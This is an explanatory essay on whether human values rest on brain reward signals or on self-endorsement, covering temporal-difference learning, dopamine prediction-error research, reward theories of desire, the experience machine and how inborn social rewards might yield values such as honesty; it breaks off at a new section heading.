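# Do human values rest on reward signals or on what people believe they value?

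## What are reward signals, and what does it mean to value something?

Human beings, like other animals, learn what to pursue partly through reward signals. A reward signal is a brain signal that raises or lowers how much the brain values whatever came just before it. Food triggers one in a hungry person, and so does relief from pain. But people also care about honesty, their children's futures and whether a theorem is true. They can say what they believe matters to them, be wrong about it, and wish that some of their wants would go away. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about how reward signals relate to what people care about, and especially about whether a person's values ultimately reduce to the rewards their brain has registered.

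"Values" here means what a person cares about for its own sake. Someone who wants money only to buy a house does not value money in this sense. The definition leaves open what caring consists of, because that is the question in dispute.

### Reward in the technical sense

In ordinary speech, a reward is a bonus for doing well, like chocolate for a child with good school marks, or anything that makes us happy. Scientists need something they can observe, but Schultz (2015) notes in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that the body has no receptors for rewards as such, the way the eye has receptors for light. Researchers therefore identify rewards by their effects on behaviour, and count anything that makes an individual "come back for more" as a reward. According to Schultz, rewards produce learning, attract the animal and give pleasure. Reward is a candidate for explaining values because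 it produces learning, which can happen without any pleasure that the learner notices.

Payment and praise are external events that may or may not trigger a reward signal in the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes primary reinforcers, which trigger this signal innately (sugar, water, pain, some social signals), from secondary reinforcers such as money and points, which trigger it through a learnt association with primary ones. Praise is harder to classify than money, because a warm smile may work innately while a certificate's effect has to be learnt.

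### Learning from surprise

Suppose a rat has learnt that a light means food, and an experimenter then starts playing a sound with the light before the food arrives. The rat still expects food from the light but learns nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin first demonstrated this effect, which psychologists call blocking. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), blocking ruled out the idea that closeness in time is enough for learning. For the rat to learn, the food has to be at least partly unexpected.

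In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into an algorithm, temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps a value estimate for each situation, which is a stored prediction of how much reward will follow from it. When one situation gives way to the next, the learner computes a prediction error:

prediction error = reward + new estimate − old estimate

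The error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, V(s) is the estimate for the previous situation, V(s′) is the estimate for the current one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to the old estimate, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate.

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx uses the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1, and nothing of value follows the cheese, so the new estimate after it is 0. On the first trial, the mouse's estimate for the sound is also 0. The error when the cheese arrives is therefore 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the estimate for the sound rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the cheese.

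| Trial | Estimate for the sound before the trial | Cheese? | Error when the cheese is due | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | yes | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | yes | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | no | 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875 | about 0.44 |

Another error occurs earlier in each trial, when the sound starts. If the sounds come at irregular times, the mouse can't tell from the silence when one is coming, so the silence has an estimate of about 0. When the sound starts, the estimate changes from about 0 to the sound's current estimate. No cheese has arrived yet, so the error equals the sound's estimate, which is 0 on the first trial, then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. As training goes on, the error at the cheese shrinks and the error at the sound grows. A light that regularly comes before the sound can then gain value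 from the sound, and in this way value spreads to things that have no innate appeal.

### The dopamine recordings

Certain neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, across wide areas of the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that the firing of these neurons matches the prediction error in the algorithm. Their evidence came from recordings of single neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst at the light instead, and no longer fired one for the juice, which the monkey now expected. When the juice did not come, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, even though this was more than a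 second after the light and no other cue marked the time. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded in these ways, and their bursts did not differ between juice and a morsel of apple.

On this account, dopamine carries the error, δ. The reward, r, is a separate quantity that the 1997 model treats as an input to the dopamine neurons from elsewhere in the brain.

Later experiments mostly support the account, though evidence for exceptions has grown. Dudhabhate and Costa list replications across tasks, species and recording methods. They also describe a causal test in which researchers used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learnt about an added cue they would normally have ignored. But dopamine neurons that serve different brain regions behave differently. In the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, dopamine release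 also rises steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which the original model does not predict.

Some critics would replace the prediction-error model. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes a 2022 proposal by Huijeong Jeong and colleagues in which learning runs backward, from an important event to the cues that came before it. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, attribute the activity they recorded to the animals' movements rather than to learning. Others have since defended the model. A commentary in Nature Neuroscience, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), cites experiments in which dopamine responses fit prediction errors once the researchers accounted for how the animals understood the task. Mesa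 (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports a finding in mice that also supports the model. The safest conclusion is that prediction errors describe at least one dopamine pathway well and that other teaching signals also exist. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, for instance, reports a dopamine signal in mice that strengthens the repetition of an action whether or not the action is rewarded.

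### Stored estimates and planning

A stored estimate, or cached value, summarises past experience in one number and leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose a woman's favourite restaurant loses its chef. Her cached value for the place stays high until a few bad dinners lower it. If she also has a model of the world, meaning some knowledge of what leads to what and how good each outcome would be, she can work out the consequences as soon as she hears the news. In a similar example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one restaurant requires a $2 bus ticket and charges $30 for food that rates 8 out of 10, while another next door charges $50 for food that rates 10. Someone who knows this can choose between them without having eaten at either. Researchers call the use of cached values model-free and planning with a world model model-based. The Encyclopedia warns that this division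 does not correspond neatly to the one between habit and deliberate action, or to separate mechanisms in the brain.

Planning matters for the dispute about values because it lets a new belief change a want immediately. But planning doesn't explain the whole want, because the planner still has to score the dinner. It is an open question what supplies that score in humans, and whether the brain computes a single value at all.

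### Wanting and liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull of a reward or of a cue for it, and that liking depends on something else. Most people assume that we want things because we enjoy them, and Robinson and Berridge similarly assumed that dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward until Berridge's experiments on rats contradicted this. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human infants do, and gape at bitter ones, so an observer can score how much they "like" a taste whether or not they work to get it. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they reacted normally when a sweet solution entered their mouths. When the dopamine system was stimulated, rats pursued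 food harder but showed no sign of liking it more.

People can even want something without noticing that they want it. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a very low dose of cocaine. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Schultz rejects this reading of dopamine, which he thinks conflicts with the evidence for its role in learning. The dispute is only about what dopamine does, so the finding that wanting and pleasure can occur separately holds whoever is right.

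### Four things that people call values

In everyday speech, people use "values" for several different states of mind, and a smoker who wants to quit can have all of them at once. When she walks past a colleague with a lit cigarette, she feels an urge to smoke. The cigarette triggers the urge, which will soon fade.

A stable desire persists even when the person who has it isn't feeling anything. A smoker who wants to live to see her grandchildren grow up still wants this while she is asleep or filling in a tax form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. By that standard, she also has a stable desire to smoke, since she makes sure every week that there are cigarettes in the house.

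She also has beliefs about her desires. She may think that she smokes for the company and would hardly miss the nicotine. She could find out that she is wrong if she spent an evening alone with a full packet and smoked anyway, just as the records showed that the cocaine users were wrong about their own choices.

Her resolution to quit is different again, because on reflection she approves of being moved by concern for her health and disapproves of the craving. This is endorsement, which philosophers analyse in competing ways. It becomes an endorsed commitment when she organises her life around it, for example by throwing out the ashtrays and counting a lapse as a failure. Endorsing a desire is more than believing that one has it, since she may know that she wants to smoke and regret wanting to.

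The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Valence & Normativity*, discusses the same kind of smoker, who wants to smoke but does not want to want to. He prefers to use "values" for what people say they value when asked, and he expects that these values often have little influence on behaviour. He explains this using valence, his term for the positive or negative charge that the brain gives to a thought. Saying "I'm going to quit" is itself an action, and the thoughts that accompany it are mostly about what kind of person the smoker is and how the listener will react, and hardly at all about going without cigarettes. A person can therefore say it sincerely and smoke an hour later. If someone who said she valued friendship neglected her friends and felt no guilt, made no excuses and did not avoid the subject, Byrnes would conclude that she did not hold that value after all.

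### Two views and three questions

Byrnes also holds that all valence traces back, however indirectly, to innate drives. If he is right, the smoker's disapproval of her craving traces back to innate drives, just as the craving does. This leads toward the reward-grounded view, on which the reward stream, the sequence of reward signals that a person's brain receives over time, ultimately determines what that person values. Her beliefs and resolutions may describe those values correctly or incorrectly, and they may change which rewards she receives, but they do not independently determine what she values.

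On the self-endorsed view, a person's beliefs about her values, and her endorsement of them, at least partly create or sustain those values. The smoker's commitment to her health could then be one of her values even while her reward signals favour the cigarette.

Arguments between the two views easily go wrong because "her values come from reward" can answer three different questions. The first is where a value came from. The smoker may have begun to care about her health after a frightening night in hospital. The second is what sustains the value, which could by now be her friends' admiration or her picture of herself as someone who quits. The third is what the value consists in, meaning what makes it true today that she cares about her health. Reward could produce or sustain a value without being what the value consists in.

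Byrnes's claim about innate drives is only about where values come from. A defender of the reward-grounded view has to add that caring about something consists of the history of reward or the brain's present responses to it. The self-endorsed view has a similar gap, because a belief might sustain a value for decades without being part of what the value is.

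## Is wanting something just having a brain that treats it as a reward?

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder answered yes in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly developed the idea in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to their reward theory, a person wants something for its own sake when her brain treats it as a reward, which means that representing the thing as having come about helps to trigger reward learning. Their claim goes further than Byrnes's because it concerns what a desire is, not only where it came from.

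*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells an earlier example about Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back to match his partner, the partner smiles, and Juan's brain releases a learning signal that makes him more likely to step that way again. If the signal came from the approval Juan saw in the smile, he wants his partner's approval for its own sake and wants the smile only as an instance of that approval.

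The theory covers stable desires, and the learning signal lasts only a moment, so Schroeder identifies a desire with the way the brain is organised rather than with the signal. The brain is organised so that a representation of the desired thing would contribute to a signal if it occurred. A trained monkey still wants juice that it fully expects, even though its dopamine neurons no longer fire for it. The juice still contributes, because it enters the calculation as r and cancels out the prediction.

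Arpaly and Schroeder reached this view by a method like that of chemistry. People knew water as the clear liquid in rivers long before they knew it was H₂O. Similarly, people know desire by its effects, above all the actions it produces, and science can find out what in the brain has those effects. Schroeder proposes the dopamine system, which he thinks is the common cause of action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this view, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days, provided it could represent them and learn from them in the right way. Critics find this hard to accept, but Schroeder can reply that nobody could have guessed the chemistry of water from the everyday idea of it either.

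### Radioman

The main rival is the action theory, the widely held view that a desire is a disposition to act. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man now known as Radioman. As Smithies recounts in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Radioman tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off, but not in order to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought that this disposition might explain why he turns on a particular radio but "does not make the act sensible", even if turning it on has no downside for him. It seems wrong to say that Radioman wants the radios on, yet the action theory implies that he does.

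The Encyclopedia gives a more ordinary case. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will cause a double fault, even though he very much wants to avoid one.

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory avoids these verdicts because it requires more for a desire than a disposition to act. Radioman's brain would also have to learn from a radio being on, and nothing in Quinn's story suggests that it does. But Pober mentions a modified Radioman whose reward system produces the right signal whenever he turns on a radio, and who is otherwise as blank as before. The reward theory implies that this Radioman wants the radios on, yet he seems no less strange than the original.

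According to Smithies, Quinn's Radioman lacks pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. The modified Radioman lacks it too, if he is just as blank. On Smithies's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines it. He supports this with Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather but are incapable of any behaviour. The Weather Watchers can want sunshine on the reward theory too, so they count against the action theory but do not help to choose between the reward theory and Smithies's. The modified Radioman helps only if every desire for something for its own sake gives a person at least some reason to act. Smithies assumes this, and acknowledges that several philosophers reject it. Neither version of Radioman is much of a problem for anyone who thinks a craving can be entirely pointless.

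### Marge and the frog legs

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system, but he thinks Arpaly and Schroeder picked the wrong state. The system tracks both the reward a person is receiving and the reward she expects. In the mouse example, the cheese supplies the received reward, r, and the stored estimate, V, is the expectation. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the mouse wants cheese because its brain is set up to register reward when cheese arrives, whereas Pober holds that it wants cheese because its brain is set up to predict reward at a sign of cheese, such as the sound.

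The difference shows up in people who are wrong about what they will enjoy. Marge has never tasted frog legs, believes she will hate them and feels disgust at the thought. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them, finishes the plate and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet.

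Suppose Marge's brain estimates the value of frog legs at 0 before the meal, and the taste is worth 1. The prediction error is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 her estimate rises to 0.5. Homer's estimate starts at 1, but the bar gives him a reward of 0, so with the same learning rate his estimate falls to 0.5.

| | Reward expected | Reward received | Did they want it beforehand? Arpaly and Schroeder | Did they want it beforehand? Pober |
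|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge, frog legs | 0 | 1 | Yes, without knowing it | No, the dinner created the desire |
| Homer, Milky Way | 1 | 0 | No, not since childhood | Yes, until it disappointed him |

Pober's judgments are closer to what most people would say. He concedes that Arpaly and Schroeder could describe the cases differently. They could say that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken but didn't know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would still provide it. Both would then have been mistaken about what they wanted, as people often are. Still, no one would naturally attribute these desires to Marge and Homer.

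Pober argues mainly from timing. A desire has to move someone before she gets what she wants, but received reward arrives only when she gets it. Expected reward rises earlier, when the light comes on or the wrapper appears, so only expected reward comes in time to cause the action. A defender of the original theory could answer that a monkey's disposition to find juice rewarding exists long before any particular sip, and that it moves the monkey through the predictions it has already produced. That seems right about the monkey, but it does not help with Marge, because her disposition had not yet produced any predictions. If she wanted frog legs all along, her desire had no effect for years.

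Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected Pober's option, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and differ in what a person should do with them. Someone with the belief should give it up if the morning is overcast, while someone with the desire would have a reason to use a machine that controlled the weather, if she had one. A state of the reward system could therefore have the content of a prediction and still function as a desire.

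The choice between the versions has practical consequences, because Arpaly and Schroeder partly excuse addicts on the ground that drugs distort the brain's predictions but not the desires themselves. But Marge's own opinion doesn't settle what she wants on either version. Pober distinguishes a belief that something will be rewarding from the reward system's prediction, which may show up as a watering mouth, and his final definition counts only the prediction. If the smell of garlic butter had raised her reward system's estimate of frog legs while she still believed she would hate them, she would have wanted them and sincerely denied it. Both versions therefore fit the reward-grounded view, though Pober's loosens the connection a little, because Homer's desire for the Milky Way reflects rewards from decades ago, not any he would get today.

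### Wanting rewards and wanting because of them

It is easy to confuse the claim that reward is what we want with the claim that reward makes us want things. The first implies that people ultimately want the reward signal itself, whatever they may think, while the second allows them to want anything. A mother whose brain learns from her son's recovery wants her son to recover, and she may never have heard of dopamine.

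Psychological hedonism has the same form as the claim that reward is what we want, with pleasure in place of reward. According to the Encyclopedia, psychological hedonists hold that people have an innate desire for pleasure and want nothing else for its own sake. Critics have complained for centuries that this turns love, friendship and the search for truth into mere means. Joseph Butler argued in the eighteenth century that it also gets the order wrong, because much of the pleasure of getting something depends on having already wanted it. For example, a football result pleases only the supporters who wanted it.

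The reward theory isn't open to the same complaint, because it doesn't treat the brain signal as the thing people want. Schroeder rejects hedonic theories of desire and distinguishes ends from means. According to a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his view is that a person wants something for its own sake if representing it can keep producing reward signals even when it is no longer associated with anything else. Suppose a chemist took up the subject to please her teacher. If the teacher's praise stops and solving a problem still drives her learning, she now wants to solve chemistry problems for their own sake. If the effect fades along with the praise, chemistry was a means to the praise. She may also want it in both ways, as a father can want his daughter to do well for her own sake and because he would lose sleep if she didn't.

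A hedonist could count reward signals as pleasures that nobody feels. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on the Brains Blog, argues that pleasure can be unconscious, citing for example the reward signals that sugar and fat in the gut produce deep in the brain. Even if that is right, it shows only that unfelt pleasure accompanies the learning, not that the chemist is pursuing it when she stays late in the laboratory.

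The complaint has more force against some details of Schroeder's theory. The desire for food comes and goes with appetite, so Schroeder concludes that people want food only as a means to keeping blood sugar, salt and the like near certain set levels. The review objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants more than this. The child has no idea what blood sugar is, so it is hard to see how the child could want the roll as a means to regulating it. If neuroscience can show that the child wants the roll only as a means, it might also show that what Juan wants for its own sake is nothing like his partner's approval. The theory allows for people to want love and science for their own sake, but it does not guarantee that they do.

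### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that people care about how their lives feel from the inside, but also want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person.

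Wireheading, which means triggering one's reward signal directly, makes the problem worse for anyone who bases values on reward, because it doesn't provide even the illusion of an achievement such as writing a novel. If a person's values come from her reward signals, the best life for her would seem to be one spent with an electrode triggering those signals, and hardly anyone believes that.

Experiments have weakened the evidence from readers' reactions to Nozick's experience machine. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, reversed the choice by asking people to imagine learning that they had lived their whole life inside the machine and could either stay or return to reality. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When he said nothing about the real life, or said they were really multimillionaire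 artists in Monaco, only about half chose to leave. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, far more people should have left for the life in Monaco. Many seem to prefer whichever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove this bias. He put something close to Nozick's original offer to one group, and 84 per cent refused it. Others judged what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half of his recent years in a machine and half in reality, so that neither life was more familiar to him. Roughly half of them favoured the machine. We can't attribute the whole difference to status quo bias, because people may also be readier to accept a comfortable illusion for a stranger than for themselves. The two studies do show that the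 high rate of refusal depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. But about half of the participants still chose reality when familiarity did not favour it, and a theory on which only experience matters has to explain why.

The reward theory of desire does not depend on these percentages. Suppose that a woman wants to write a novel. Inside the machine, her brain would represent the novel as finished and produce the matching reward signals, but there would be no novel, so she would not have got what she wanted. With a bare electrode, her brain would not even represent a novel. She decides whether to plug in based on the desires she has now, and they can lead her to refuse. The conclusion that wireheading is the best life needs a further premise, such as that a life goes better the more reward signals it contains, and a theory of what desires are does not supply one. The objection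 therefore refutes the claim that reward is what we want, but not the claim that reward makes us want things.

Once she plugged in, her brain would soon learn to expect more reward at the sight of the switch. On Pober's version, this means she would come to want the stimulation. A defender of the reward-grounded view then has to say whether this new desire expresses her values as fully as the desire to write the novel did. If the reward stream determines what a person values, it is not obvious how the defender could deny that it does.

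### Does the brain have the signal that the theory needs?

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain assigns values to things in the way that much talk about reward assumes. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), define value as a single number for an item's worth, on one scale that covers apples, money and free time. The activity of many neurons rises and falls with value, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. But it also rises and falls with attention, the vigour of a movement and the identity of the thing on offer. In an experiment from 1999, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Neurons that encoded a fixed number for each item would have responded the same way in both cases. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter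 test of whether neurons respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. They knew of nobody who had run this test.

They also cite a behavioural experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learnt which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two other options lost money less often. The experimenters then offered them a choice between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. People tended to choose the losing option, even though it was worth less. This makes sense if they had learnt "choose this one" and "avoid that one" within each pair and had not stored values they could compare across the pairs.

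Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn directly what to do, and they describe a model with a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation as a whole and computes prediction errors. The actor uses those errors to strengthen or weaken tendencies to act. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough training, the actor's strengths for them may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then reliably takes the third action, one of the two best, but keeps no record that the fourth is just as good.

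This model still learns from reward, because the critic must register how much reward has arrived to compute a prediction error. Hayden and Niv accept that such models may need to put different rewards on a common scale, though not one that meets economists' standards of consistency. Learning from reward is enough to make the model compatible with Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which requires only that the brain treat some things as rewards when they come about. The model is a bigger problem for Pober, who identifies a desire with an expectation of reward from a particular thing, because its critic has expectations only about whole situations and its actor has only tendencies to act. Pober writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has challenged the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward values, but Hayden and Niv had come close to doing so three years earlier.

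The value signal also has defenders. The philosopher Chandra Sripada set out a "valuationist" model of the human agent in 2025, and the preprint *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* replies systematically to the critics. It distinguishes between a common scale the brain uses for choosing and one it uses for learning. Palminteri's result is evidence against a common scale for choosing. The reward theory requires a common scale at most for learning, and perhaps only for saying which of two desires is stronger. Without any shared scale, there might be no fact about whether a man wants his brother's happiness more than he wants to finish his thesis. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* defends a similar view, that people can compare options only relative to a specific value, such as a current goal.

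Dopamine raises a separate difficulty, because Schroeder identified the reward system with particular dopamine circuits. According to the review of his book, about 14 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire at unpleasant events such as pain, at least while the animal might be able to control them. Jeong and colleagues propose that the brain works backward from an important event to its causes, which would replace the prediction-error account of dopamine. Something in the brain would still have to mark certain events as important, and a defender of the reward theory could identify desires with whatever does the marking. Pober leaves the anatomy open for now and describes the reward system only by what it does.

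He cannot leave it open for ever, because his method requires the word "desire" to refer to a real kind in the brain. The philosopher Paul Griffiths used the same method to conclude that emotion is at least two different kinds of thing, just as jade is two different minerals, and that scientists should therefore drop the term "emotion". The brain appears to have several teaching signals, including one that strengthens repeated actions whether or not they bring reward. If these signals have too little in common to form a single kind, then by Pober's own standard wanting is not any single brain state.

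## How could simple inborn rewards produce values such as honesty or love of science?

Suppose a biologist called Ines finds a mistake in a paper she published two years ago. Only she has the raw data, so nobody else will notice, and admitting the mistake will probably cost her a grant. She writes to the journal anyway. On the reward-grounded view, her concern for honesty must trace back to reward signals, but it is hard to see which ones, since honesty has no taste and relieves no pain. According to the reward theory of desire, she can want honesty for its own sake if her brain treats it as a reward, but the theory doesn't explain how her brain came to do so.

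Some inborn rewards are a little closer to these values than food, water and the avoidance of pain are. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence for two further kinds, one social and one based on curiosity. In every culture studied, very young children seek closeness with adults, help them and share their attention. Young children also pursue novelty and surprise when they gain nothing else from it. Love of science could therefore build on curiosity, although Rigoli wonders whether curiosity is really an inborn reward, since a toy's novelty value wears off as the child gets used to it. Honesty is harder to explain, because no obvious inborn reward makes a child want to tell the truth when a lie would work better.

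### Cues that become rewards

A rat that has learnt that a light means food will press a lever just to turn on the light, even if no food follows. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. It resembles what would have to happen for people to value honesty, because the rat comes to work for something with no innate appeal. But perhaps the rat still expects food and values the light only as a means to it.

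Rigoli describes a 2005 experiment in which John Parkinson and colleagues tested whether rats wanted a reward cue for itself or only as a way to get the reward. They trained rats to associate a visual cue with sugar water, then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so that the sugar water lost its appeal. The rats still worked for the cue, although they would have stopped if they had wanted it only as a way to get sugar water.

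A signal two steps removed from food may depend even less on food for its value. Robert Rescorla taught animals that a light meant food and then, with no food present, that a tone meant the light. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone. Rigoli infers that they valued the light partly as a sign of food and the tone for itself. However, these reactions were reflex-like, and nobody has yet checked whether animals would also work for the tone.

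Rigoli concludes that cached values contribute to the scores a planner gives to outcomes, which is one answer to the open question of where those scores come from. This may also explain why people would have evolved to treat a means as an end. A chess player can't trace every move to checkmate, so it helps to treat a strong position as good in itself. Similarly, someone who simply wants money doesn't have to work out each time what it will buy.

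At six, Ines breaks a vase, owns up, and gets a hug from her father. If she expected a scolding, its absence could also act as a reward, since animals prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming. After enough such episodes, owning up could acquire a value of its own.

Honesty is more abstract than the rat's light, which the rat can see. It has to cover expense claims, exam papers and a letter to a journal as well as Ines owning up to her father about a vase. Rigoli suggests that the brain generalises. A man who has learnt to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to his parents might infer that he values respect for tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. In the same way, Ines could infer that she values honesty from owning up about the vase, returning extra change to a shop and not copying homework. Rigoli stresses that this is untested speculation.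 Even if it is right, reward would not produce honesty unaided, because Ines would also have to infer what she values, much as people do when they adopt a value by interpreting their own behaviour.

### Wanting what other people want

Ines may also have picked up honesty by watching others. Most learning by observation teaches people how to get things they already want. A child who sees another child get a sweet for saying "please" learns how to get sweets. Rigoli's best evidence that observers can also come to want something new is a 2008 experiment by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs made no difference to their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children had done to get them. When the first group went back to work, the discs improved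 their performance.

According to Rigoli, the children had come to want the discs for their own sake, because they had seen no link between the discs and anything else they wanted. But they could have wanted to be like the other children, which would make the disc a means to an inborn social reward. Rigoli considers this explanation for other kinds of imitation. He also mentions a less favourable result, in which reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it.

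If imitation does create new ends, Ines could have come to value honesty by seeing her supervisor withdraw his own paper, even though nobody rewarded either of them. Being told that honesty matters might have a similar effect, but Rigoli doubts that instruction is a separate way of acquiring values. A child who obeys an instruction to tell the truth may only want approval, and if she does come to value truth-telling for itself, the approval or the adult's example could be the cause.

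### Why learnt values should fade

A problem with conditioned reinforcement is that a rewarding cue should lose part of its value each time no inborn reward follows it, just as the mouse's estimate for the sound fell when the cheese did not arrive. Animals do eventually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with an inborn reward, which psychologists call extinction. Parkinson's experiment with rats showed that a cue can stay valuable after the food it signaled loses its appeal, but not that it stays valuable through any number of unrewarded presses.

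This account predicts that if every inborn reward behind Ines's honesty stopped, she would stay honest for a time and then become less and less honest. This decline would depend on her experience, because her brain would not revise its estimate for a temptation she never met again.

Adults don't seem to lose their values like this. Rigoli cites a large body of evidence that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them. One possible reason is that extinction hides a learnt response without erasing it. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one chamber may start again in another, or after some time has passed, though researchers haven't established whether learnt ends behave the same way. Another possibility is that the rewards never stopped. Colleagues trust Ines and say so, which could keep her honest for forty years. The stability of adult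 values is therefore poor evidence that a value can survive without reward.

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, which he called the functional autonomy of motives. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea when he is old and wealthy. A student may choose a subject to please his parents and end up absorbed in it for life. If Ines's honesty has become autonomous, it should continue after the hugs and the trust have ended.

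Allport was right that a motive can outlast the reason it began, but his examples do not show that it can last without any reward. The old sailor may enjoy the smell of a harbour, and solving a problem rewards the student's curiosity. In both cases the original reward has gone, but others may have taken its place. To show that a motive can persist without reward, Allport would have needed a sailor who still wanted to go to sea even though he got nothing from it, not even pleasure in remembering it.

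### Inborn social rewards

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes writes that a desire lasts only while it captures a real pattern in what the brain rewards, so it disappears when the reward stops. He thinks honesty lasts because people are born with social rewards that keep coming. Other work also treats approval as a kind of reinforcement. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, for example, argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history. Byrnes adds a proposal about where in the brain the reward comes from.

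He proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain, that responds to what other people seem to feel. Its output depends on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of you and bad when they don't |
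| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them is attractive |

Sympathy Reward gives Ines one motive to report her mistake, because she can picture a student in another laboratory wasting a year on her false result. But sympathy alone would not make her honest, since it also gives her a motive to lie whenever the truth would hurt someone. Byrnes points out that people can also escape the discomfort of sympathy by ignoring the person who suffers.

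Approval Reward fits honesty better. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that it makes people want to live in ways that their friends and idols admire. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they look up to the older teenagers. If Ines admired scientists who cared about getting things right, honesty became rewarding for her, but the same process would have taught her ruthlessness if she had admired ruthless scientists. This accounts for differences between groups, but not for why anyone admired honesty in the first place. A reader of the post raised a similar problem about punishing people who break norms, arguing that approval could keep the practice going but something else must have started it. Byrnes replied that conflicts begin over things unrelated to approval, such as one sister wanting pizza and the other sushi, and that everyone then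 learns what anger reveals about a person's preferences. Honesty could plausibly have a similar beginning, since a liar can deprive other people of food, money or safety.

### Approval when nobody is watching

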